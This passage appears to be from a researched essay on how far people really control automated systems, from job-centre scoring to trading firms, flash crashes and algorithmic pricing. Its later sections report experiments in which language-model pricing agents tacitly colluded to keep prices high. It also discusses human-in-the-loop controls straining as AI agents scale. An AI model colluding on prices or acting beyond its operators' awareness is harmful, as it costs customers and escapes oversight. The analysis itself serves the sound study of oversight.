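### Three field studies of older systems

The most informative workplace studies of people overriding automated recommendations are about fairly simple scoring systems from the 2010s. Unlike today's language models, these systems did not write persuasive reasons for their recommendations.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. The software then turned 24 pieces of information into a score and proposed a profile. The clerk could change the profile but had to give a reason. Clerks rarely did so, and the reported share of profiles changed ranges from 0.6% to just under 4%.

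HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks also sometimes influenced the result through the answers they entered, which a count of changed profiles misses. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that researchers had focused on the mental shortcuts of people like these clerks and neglected their circumstances. It finds that policy, organization, professional standing and technology all affect whether frontline staff can oversee such a system.

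Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more willing to disagree with their software. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which cases the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that rates each case from 1 to 20. It labeled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. The county later discovered that a fault had made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues could then compare the scores workers saw in 11,802 referrals with those they should have seen.

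The workers sent 66% of the cases labeled mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underrated ones for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. The later investigations suggest that they were right, since investigators accepted more than half of the underrated cases they visited for services, but only 15% of the others.

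De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped workers catch the tool's mistakes. Workers could still open the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had time to read them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study examined past decisions, so it could not test these explanations separately. If the workers' earlier training made the difference, people who start the job after such a tool arrives may be worse at catching its mistakes.

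The difference between the two workplaces is hard to explain by how difficult it was to object, because needing a supervisor's approval is probably a bigger obstacle than having to give a written reason. But the Polish study had nothing like the Allegheny fault, which made it possible to tell which scores were wrong, so it is unclear how many bad profiles the Polish clerks let through.

In the third study, people used their authority freely but often badly. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they liked. The data cover 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires after the test was introduced.

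Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went without a job. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for the ratings of the available applicants. Turnover matters a great deal in these jobs, where the median worker stays only 99 days. At the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers also did not find that exceptions brought in more productive people. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not measure, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

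The researchers did not run an experiment that gave some managers discretion and withheld it from others. They also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been green applicants who turned the job down. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the result comes from particular firms and jobs and does not establish that less human discretion is always better.

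### When overriding is real and when it helps

A person can really override a recommendation only if they can form a judgment that doesn't depend on it and act on that judgment without too great a burden. The Allegheny workers and the hiring managers met this standard, and many judges apparently do too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time. The reviewer with 4,000 cases meets the standard for at most 96 of them. But the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether people are using their authority well, and the hiring managers would have done better with fewer.

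Overriding a system's recommendation helps when people have information the system lacks, can tell when that information should outweigh the recommendation, and want the same outcome as the organization. The hiring managers probably either misjudged when to override or wanted a different outcome.

A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies fits this account. According to the summary in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in tasks that involved decisions. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people, but better than either alone where it did not. A likely reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at spotting its mistakes, so many of their corrections introduce new errors. Wilson and colleagues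 object to advertising a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without evidence that the person has any effect.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomized trial in which doctors who worked with AI made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI on its own. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in child protection, with a sample of 4,681, in which some workers had an algorithm's support when they chose which cases to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that it led them to concentrate on information that complemented the algorithm's score. Using a simulation rather than the trial itself, Grimon and Mills estimate that workers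 with the algorithm would also do better than the algorithm alone.

AI can also reduce the time a person needs to become informed, which raises $E$. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles court that checks each legal requirement, makes a recommendation and highlights the passages in the case file that support it. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the experiment does not show how carefully an attorney with four minutes per case would read the highlighted passages. If the court used the time saved to give each attorney more cases, $E$ could also fall back to its original level.

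## Trading firms: goals, limits and the power to stop

Trading firms handed decisions to software early. A loan officer could in principle read every file, but nobody can read every order when software sends hundreds a second. People at a trading firm therefore have to control the software beforehand, by setting goals and limits, or afterwards, by stopping trading that has already begun.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a report on AI, describes two kinds of firm that have used quantitative techniques for decades: principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and some hedge funds that follow systematic strategies. In many of their strategies, a model predicts the price of a security, and further layers of software constrain how the firm acts on the prediction, for instance by limiting risk or setting how long it aims to hold a position.

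### One order from start to finish

A hypothetical principal trading firm buys and sells European shares. Its partners want to make money from price movements over minutes, and to lose no more than €2 million on any day.

The firm's researchers train the prediction model on past prices. They choose what the training should minimize, which in price prediction is generally the mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - p_i)^2$$

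Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's prediction for case $i$ in the training data and $p_i$ is the actual price. The formula measures only accuracy. It has no term for how much the firm can afford to lose or whether a trade would be legal, so people have to set those limits separately. They also have to judge when the model is ready, because a model that fits past data too closely can do well in tests on historical data and then fail in live trading.

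One morning the model predicts that a share priced at €50.00 will be worth €50.10 in ten minutes. Trading costs 4 cents a share, and the firm's rule is to buy whenever the expected gain after costs is at least 2 cents. Here the gain is 6 cents, so the software decides to buy. The risk managers have capped the position at 20,000 shares and the firm already holds 12,000, so the software orders 8,000. One large order would tend to push the price up, so an execution algorithm splits this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and chooses the time, size and exchange for each.

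The strategy trades without approval from the trader who watches it. Her screen shows positions, profits and losses, and a warning if a figure nears its limit. She can cancel the unfilled part of an order or switch the strategy off. A risk manager can lower the limit or cut the firm's connection to an exchange, and some software blocks oversized orders automatically.

No person decided to buy 8,000 shares, but a risk manager could have prevented the purchase, without knowing it was coming, by setting the cap at 12,000 that morning. Rules this strict determine most of each trade in advance, except for the prediction. The researchers chose the data and the objective, but nobody chose the predicted price of €50.10, and if the model is a neural network, they may be unable to explain why it didn't predict €49.90.

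| Decision | Who makes it at this firm | What could weaken their control |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The partners | Software that comes to propose most of the strategies they consider |
| Setting rules | Researchers and risk managers | Models that choose their own position sizes or limits |
| Deciding single cases | Software, within those rules | People have already given this up |
| Overriding | Traders, risk managers and automatic blocks | Speed, unreadable warnings, code that nobody on duty understands |

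A bank that trades for clients may divide the work differently, with a person entering the parent order and an algorithm handling only the child orders. This leaves more of each case to a person but adds the risk of a typing error.

### How much autonomy firms report

In April 2025 the Bank of England found that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. Where principal trading firms and systematic hedge funds used neural networks, they did so "largely as rules-based systems with human-in-the-loop". The report defines "human-in-the-loop" much more loosely than the term suggests. Its definition covers building AI systems with human input, so the imaginary firm would qualify even though nobody there approves orders.

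Some firms were experimenting with models that could trade with minimal human involvement, which the report describes as hard for several reasons. A model that decides what to buy, when, how much, and how to respond to other traders needs far more high-quality data than one that only predicts a price, and in many markets that data is scarce. Neural networks can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike their training data. Risk managers may not understand why a model has taken a position, and a model with enough autonomy might break the rules against market abuse. The gains were also uncertain. In their experiments, firms had generally found no single technique that did better than the others across a range of tasks, even when they included older strategies in the comparison.

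Given this last finding, a trading firm that kept people in charge of its strategies in 2025 was probably not giving up much profit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to delegate, and that pressure would be much stronger if autonomous models began to outperform people.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, surveyed AI use across UK finance, not only in trading firms. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 24% of the uses with some autonomous decision-making were semi-autonomous, meaning they made a range of decisions on their own but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones. Most of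 the models had only a small impact, for instance because they affected few customers.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that in the 2026 edition of the survey, published in October, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. Since 105 firms answered the detailed questions, that 2% represents about two firms. The 2024 figure was also 2%, but it was a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the two figures can't show whether autonomy rose, fell or stayed level.

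Firms without broadly autonomous agents may still let software decide individual cases. In the 2026 survey, 46% had systems that could carry out actions within predefined rules, as the imaginary firm's system does when it buys 8,000 shares. Only 22% reported agents that need a person's approval for certain actions.

Firms are more cautious about trading itself. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, even counting their plans for the coming year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes a *Financial Times* report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. Such a policy still allows extensive automation, because a bank can truthfully say that AI does not decide its trades while an execution algorithm chooses the time, size and destination of every child order.

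The same article also reports, however, that only 24% of surveyed firms said they deeply understood the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances of safety. A firm in this position may struggle to tell when it should switch off a supplier's system, even though it can do so at any time.

### Control when nobody can approve each action

Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, according to *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech by Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. She warned that this could change quickly. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", and that firms may need more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements.

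Research is low-risk because a bad idea costs little until somebody trades on it, but it may matter more for authority than trading does. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, reports that AI at the hedge fund Bridgewater suggests research questions without being asked. Staff can reject a suggestion but, like the hospital manager choosing a supplier, they may never consider what the software left out. An agent that does research could eventually influence a firm's strategy more than an agent that executes trades within tight limits. This is a possibility, not a finding about Bridgewater, where researchers presumably also come up with many questions themselves.

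People who can't approve every action can still decide which agents exist and what each one can access. Two Sigma, another investment firm, automatically tracks who owns each agent and which tools it can use. A record like this helps a firm find the responsible person when something goes wrong, but it doesn't help that person respond faster.

Doubts about such controls grew during 2026. In February, Jakubowski's *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) reported that industry participants saw existing control concepts coming under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

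Breeden asked whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Part of her concern is that many agents might respond in the same way and deepen a fall in prices, which no single firm could prevent with its own controls. But a stop control at any level helps only if the people who hold it are able to use it. Two failures at trading firms, neither involving anything like a modern AI agent, show how people can lack that ability.

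### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker whose automated router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders into the market. On August 1, 2012, while processing 212 small orders from retail customers, SMARS sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. Knight traded over 397 million shares and, as City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports, ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions.

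The cause was mundane. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Feldman's summary of the case for law students, explains that Knight had changed the router's code, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and no other technician checked. The old code had a feature that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was full, but Knight had moved the feature at some point and never retested the code. The server therefore kept filling orders that were already complete.

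Knight owned the router, and its staff had the authority to switch it off. Instead they tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who knows nothing can refuse every proposal, and then nothing happens. Knight's staff had no such safe default, because the router could keep trading without anyone's approval. At the episode's average rate, it traded nearly 9 million shares for each minute they spent on diagnosis.

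In hindsight, Knight should have disconnected everything at once. That decision would have been harder at the time. People will hesitate to use a stop control that halts the whole business, and shutting down the router would also have cut off customers' legitimate orders. Staff may also have believed that one more repair would fix the problem.

Detecting the fault, on the other hand, did not require anyone to understand it. A router should never buy more shares for a customer than the customer ordered. If a parent order is for $Q$ shares and its child orders have so far bought $q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_k$, then at every moment

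$$q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_k \le Q$$

A separate program could have checked this sum and halted the router as soon as the total exceeded $Q$, and people could have looked for the cause afterwards. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's commentary, lists among its lessons that firms should have controls to halt a system when it behaves abnormally. With such a control, software makes the first decision to stop, but under a rule that people wrote in calmer circumstances. Those people have more authority than technicians who are free to intervene but don't know how.

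Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the SEC's market access rule. The SEC (2013) found that the company lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls were effective. Such reviews matter because a stop control can go unused for years, and a firm that never tests it may not discover that it doesn't work until it is needed.

### Seven hundred and eleven warnings at Citigroup

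At Citigroup ten years later, software issued warnings about a human trader's mistake. On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty* explains that the trader typed that value into the field for the number of units. According to the FCA, this created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

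A pop-up window then presented 711 warnings. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* records the findings of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises large financial firms. It reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which an individual trader could not override, and 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could. The window showed only 18 lines at a time, and the trader could override all the soft blocks without scrolling down. The trader did so, still unaware of the typing error.

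Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm designed to sell portions of it over the rest of the day. According to Better Regulation, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges by the time the trader cancelled the order. That was about 24 times the intended sale, though less than 1% of what the algorithm had received. The FCA and the PRA together fined the firm more than £61 million.

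The trader had two chances to stop the order. The first came with the warnings that appeared before any sale, which had no effect. The second was to cancel the order once selling had begun, and this worked largely because the algorithm was selling slowly. If it had been built to finish in ten minutes, cancelling at the same moment would have saved much less. The usefulness of a cancel button therefore depends partly on the schedule that someone else chose for the algorithm.

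The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to read every warning. The design of a single window caused this problem, whereas the reviewer with 4,000 cases faces a similar one because of the volume of her work. One prominent line showing the basket's total value, with a prompt for the trader to retype it, might have been more effective than the other 710 warnings combined. The PRA concluded that the pop-ups were of limited use as a control because traders could easily click through them.

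The trader had the authority to override all 646 soft warnings and did so without knowing what most of them were. In a statistical record of human control, this episode would appear as a 100% override rate, as if a person had been firmly in command of the software.

At least some of the protection that did work came from Citigroup's hard blocks, which traders could not lift. These blocks applied a rule set in advance instead of leaving the decision to the trader. This shifted authority from individual traders to the people responsible for the firm's risk. It also means that a client with a legitimate but unusually large order has to wait for someone senior to approve it. The PRA's findings suggest that Citigroup had let traders make too many decisions with just a click.

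The two firms needed different remedies. Knight's staff knew that something was wrong but not which action would stop it, so more warnings would have done little. A better cancel button would have done little for Citigroup until someone noticed the error, because its trader already knew how to stop the order but did not realize that anything was wrong.

### Jobs in trading

This evidence about control does not show how many people trading firms employ. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious stake in that forecast. It also concerns the future, so it provides little evidence of what happened to employment while algorithms were taking over the execution of orders.

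The two reasons they give would have different consequences for authority. If firms keep traders because agents might go rogue, the traders' job is to supervise, and the Citigroup error shows how ineffective supervision can be. If firms keep them because clients like dealing with people, firms could employ many traders while software makes every decision about price and timing.

Measuring the effect on jobs would require separate counts of traders, engineers and other staff over a long period. If a firm goes from 100 traders and 20 engineers to 20 traders and 100 engineers, its total employment is still 120, but four-fifths of the trading jobs have disappeared, and most of the staff now build the software that makes individual trading decisions. Occupational statistics can hide this change. In the United States, they count securities traders together with brokers and other financial sales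 agents, whose numbers may change for unrelated reasons.

Traders' expectations are too weak as evidence to place trading in either the upper or the lower row of the table of jobs and authority. Even a precise count of traders would leave out the risk managers and programmers who set the limits at firms like these.

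## Market outcomes that no firm chose

Prices could collapse even if every trading firm had sensible limits, readable warnings and a cancel button that its staff knew how to use. Prices come from the orders of thousands of participants, and each firm's controls cover only its own orders. Even a very well-run firm can be "outcome agnostic", the Bank of England's term for firms that lack the information or the incentive to consider how their actions affect the whole system.

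### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a report on the episode that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length and add an analysis of trading in the E-mini, the futures contract in which the fall began. The E-mini tracks the S&P 500 share index, and each contract was then worth about $50,000.

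Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. It used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

This rule makes the seller slow down when the market is quiet, but it works only if high volume means that many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in large quantities and holds very little for long. As prices fell, they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In the last 15 seconds or so before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call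 this the "hot potato" effect.

A simple model shows why this matters for a seller who follows volume. Let $V_0$ be the volume per minute without the algorithm and $s_t$ the number of contracts it sells in minute $t$. Suppose each contract it sells leads to $m$ contracts of trading altogether, counting the sale itself and every time somebody passes the contract on. Then

$$s_{t+1} = 0.09\,(V_0 + m\,s_t)$$

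If $V_0$ is 10,000, the algorithm's sales settle at these levels:

| Trading per contract sold ($m$) | Contracts the algorithm sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No stable level: sales keep growing |

The fund chose the 9%, but nobody chose $m$, which depends on how everyone else's software responds. In this example, $m$ determines whether the sale stays steady or runs away. The numbers are invented, and the real value of $m$ is hard to estimate from the trading records because many other people were selling too.

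In the actual market, the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By 2:45:28 p.m., the orders waiting to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues think such pauses give slower participants time to decide what price they would pay, and they recommend using them more.

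The pause applied only to the E-mini. While it was recovering, some individual shares and funds kept falling because there were so few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 300 securities changed hands in more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades were for ordinary investors. Shares trade on several competing exchanges, which makes a brief pause difficult to coordinate.

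Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders managed their holdings while prices fell much as they had on the three previous days. The pressure came from longer-term sellers, who sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. Yet in a survey that June, over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the volatility.

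Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders bear some of the blame because these traders accelerated the fall. High-frequency traders habitually take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. On the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of purchases that executed immediately, but almost 58% of the last 100 contracts bought before a price rise. This habit moves prices a few milliseconds early in a calm market, but uses up the remaining buyers faster in a falling one. The paper's conclusion differs more from the popular view than from the official report, which drew on an early version of the analysis. Few outsiders can check it, since the data are confidential and the CFTC later closed academic access to them.

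A faulty router caused the trouble at Knight Capital, but on May 6 the fund's algorithm followed its instructions and the fast traders followed their usual strategies. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit" and described how the disruption spread between markets within minutes. Still, the fund's staff had more influence than this suggests. They chose a rule with no price limit, and an instruction to stop selling after a 2% fall would have interrupted the program well before the low point.

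### How pricing software learned to keep prices high

People wrote the fund's rule, even if they did not foresee its effects, but some pricing software works out its own rules. Algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set and change prices, was already common by 2015, when more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices. Simple programs follow an instruction such as "stay one cent below the cheapest rival". Learning programs try different prices and repeat the ones that earn the most.

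Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put such programs in charge of two simulated firms selling similar products. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round, so it could find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a table with one entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all, and each entry estimated the present and future profit from charging that price. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

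$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \delta\,Q_{\text{best}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $Q_{\text{best}}$ is the highest entry for the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose an entry is 5.00, the firm earns 0.30, and the best entry in the next situation is 5.20. With $\alpha$ = 0.15 and $\delta$ = 0.95, the entry rises to about 5.04. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest entry. This method, called Q-learning, contains no reference to cooperation or the rival's profit.

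Each product cost 1 to make. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, puts the competitive price in this market at about 1.47 and the price a monopolist would charge at about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between the two with

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ the profit under monopoly pricing. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across all the learning settings they tried with two firms, $\Delta$ lay between 70% and 90%. In their main example it was 85%, which means that a firm earned about 0.32 per round instead of the 0.22 it would have earned under competition. With three firms $\Delta$ fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

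To test whether the high profits reflected collusion or only a failure to learn how to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the first cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more than it gained. Economists call this pattern tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a cut.

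The programs also competed when retaliation couldn't work. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits, and lowering $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, reduced $\Delta$ to 16%.

However, the programs learned slowly. At one typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than a year and a half if they change prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept, but add that prices began to rise much earlier.

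Prices also depend on the type of program. Some of the critics Lee lists attribute apparently collusive prices to programs that have not explored enough alternatives. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB had reached competitive prices. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the maximum. A manager who chooses between two pricing products on technical grounds may therefore be unknowingly choosing between competitive and near-monopoly prices.

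### Evidence from petrol stations and simulated trading

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues found that margins rose in local markets with two competitors after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins by predicting demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too. The pattern fits tacit collusion better, although margins alone can't show whether the programs had learned to retaliate. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rise when some can change prices faster than others, so software may also raise prices in other ways.

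Financial markets may have the same problem. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated learning programs that traded on private information about an asset's value. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. In some conditions this happened because they had learned to punish rivals that traded too much, and in others because their learning had all gone wrong in the same way. In either case, staff at any one firm would see only a profitable strategy. The Bank of England warns that such models might collude or otherwise manipulate markets "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

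### Language models as price setters

Language models need far fewer than hundreds of thousands of rounds to raise prices. Lee had them run four competing firms for 200 rounds and repeated each market 20 times. Lee instructed each model to maximize long-run profit and gave it its costs and the permitted price range, but didn't mention cooperation or undercutting. The models couldn't communicate.

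The temptation to undercut was strong. At the monopoly price each firm earned 0.20 per round. A firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stood still would earn 0.34 and push each rival down to 0.08. Two of the four models nevertheless kept most of the monopoly profit when they competed against copies of themselves:

| Sellers | Number of firms | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs (Calvano and colleagues) | 2 | 85% |
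| Q-learning programs (Calvano and colleagues) | 3 | 64% |
| Q-learning programs (Calvano and colleagues) | 4 | 56% |
| Claude (Lee) | 4 | 79% |
| Gemini (Lee) | 4 | 72% |
| DeepSeek (Lee) | 4 | 24% |
| GPT (Lee) | 4 | None |

In the last row, GPT's prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers paid even more while the sellers lost business. Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and stronger models may behave differently.

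When Lee mixed the models, Gemini opened with the highest price and kept it high. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Of the three models that colluded, DeepSeek earned the most and Gemini the least. A regulator who fined whichever firm led prices upward would often fine the one that benefited least from the collusion.

Mixing AI models did not reduce collusion on average in Lee's experiment, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) develops a theoretical model in which some differences between agents do reduce it. If one agent is less patient than another, meaning that it gives less weight to future profits, it has a stronger incentive to undercut now because later retaliation matters less to it. The two results are compatible because agents from different companies may be equally patient.

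How a firm sets up its pricing agent can matter as much as which model it buys. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high, even for identical products, if they saw rivals' past prices and set a price every round. Prices fell toward the competitive level when two sellers used a different setup, in which each model received a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and returned a set of probabilities from which software drew the prices. A firm might well choose this second setup just to save money, since it calls the language model far less often.

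*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues claim their earlier experiment was the first to study such collusion among language models. In Lee's summary of that experiment, apparently innocuous changes to the wording of the instructions altered how far the agents colluded. The person who writes the instructions therefore influences what customers pay, but probably can't tell in advance whether a given sentence will raise or lower the price.

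### When many firms use the same model

The Bank of England is also concerned that trading firms may rely on the same few models or datasets and so take similar positions. Ten funds might each use a model that sells everything on one day in ten. If the models are independent, the chance that all ten funds sell on a particular day is one in ten billion, but if all ten use the same model, the chance is one in ten. In both cases, each fund's risk manager sees a record of a model that sells on a tenth of all days, and can't tell from that record whether the other nine funds will sell at the same time.

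AI could also make firms' behavior more varied. The Bank notes that AI may help investment managers tailor portfolios to each client, and that better risk management could mean fewer firms have to sell in a panic. But a trading model might learn to profit from market stress and act to make it more likely.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether language-model agents herd. Researchers will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether this amplifies shocks, and which interventions change it. The BIS plans to produce a proof-of-concept report. The project page, last updated on June 4, 2026, lists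 the work as ongoing and gives no results, so for now herding among these agents is a plausible but unmeasured risk.

Breeden raises the option of building public policy aims into the agents' objectives. A fund's agent might then accept a slightly lower return to avoid selling into a falling market. This would make firms less outcome agnostic, but somebody would have to decide how much return to give up for stability. If regulators decided, they would gain a say over trading strategies that firms now set.

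### Did anyone ever choose a market price?

An obvious objection to treating any of this as a loss of control is that nobody chose market outcomes before automation, so software can't have taken that choice from anyone. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson observed that many institutions result from human action without anyone having designed them. The economist Friedrich Hayek applied a similar idea to prices in 1945. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek thought this was a great strength of markets, because no planner could gather everything that buyers and sellers know. Markets also crashed before they used computers, as in 1929.

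The objection is right about market prices. Authority has been lost only if somebody could once choose or stop something and now can't, so an outcome that nobody chose isn't necessarily a transfer of authority to machines. To see whether automation has caused such a loss, it helps to look at how fast events move, whether participants can explain them, and whether anyone can step in.

No one could have weighed up what was happening in the final 15 seconds of the flash crash, whereas traders in 1929 had hours to change their minds. But the exchange could still pause trading, because its staff had written a rule for this in advance. The power to override the market had moved from the people watching it to the people who designed its safeguards. Speed affects shop prices differently, by giving shops less reason to cut them. If a rival's software matches a cut within minutes, the cut attracts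 extra customers only for those minutes.

Market outcomes have become harder to explain, though not impossible. Regulators needed almost five months to explain 36 minutes of trading, but their account was coherent. Pricing programs may be harder to explain. Calvano and colleagues could inspect every entry in their programs' tables and still couldn't describe a typical strategy, because each pair of programs had arrived at its own strategy. Language models give written reasons for their prices, but Lee does not treat these as evidence of why a model acted, since they may not match the process that produced its answer.

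A seller can easily switch off the software and set a lower price by hand, but has no reason to if the software earns it more. Customers would like someone to intervene but can't make it happen. A competition authority might try, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement between firms, and in these experiments there isn't one. Legislators could remove this obstacle by changing the law.

People can collude tacitly without software, as when two petrol station owners on the same road each realize that a price war would hurt them both. A review quoted by Calvano and colleagues found that tacit collusion in laboratory experiments was frequent with two human sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, though some later experiments found more of it in larger groups. The programs in the table above colluded in markets with four sellers, so automation might bring high prices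 to markets where people would have failed to sustain them.

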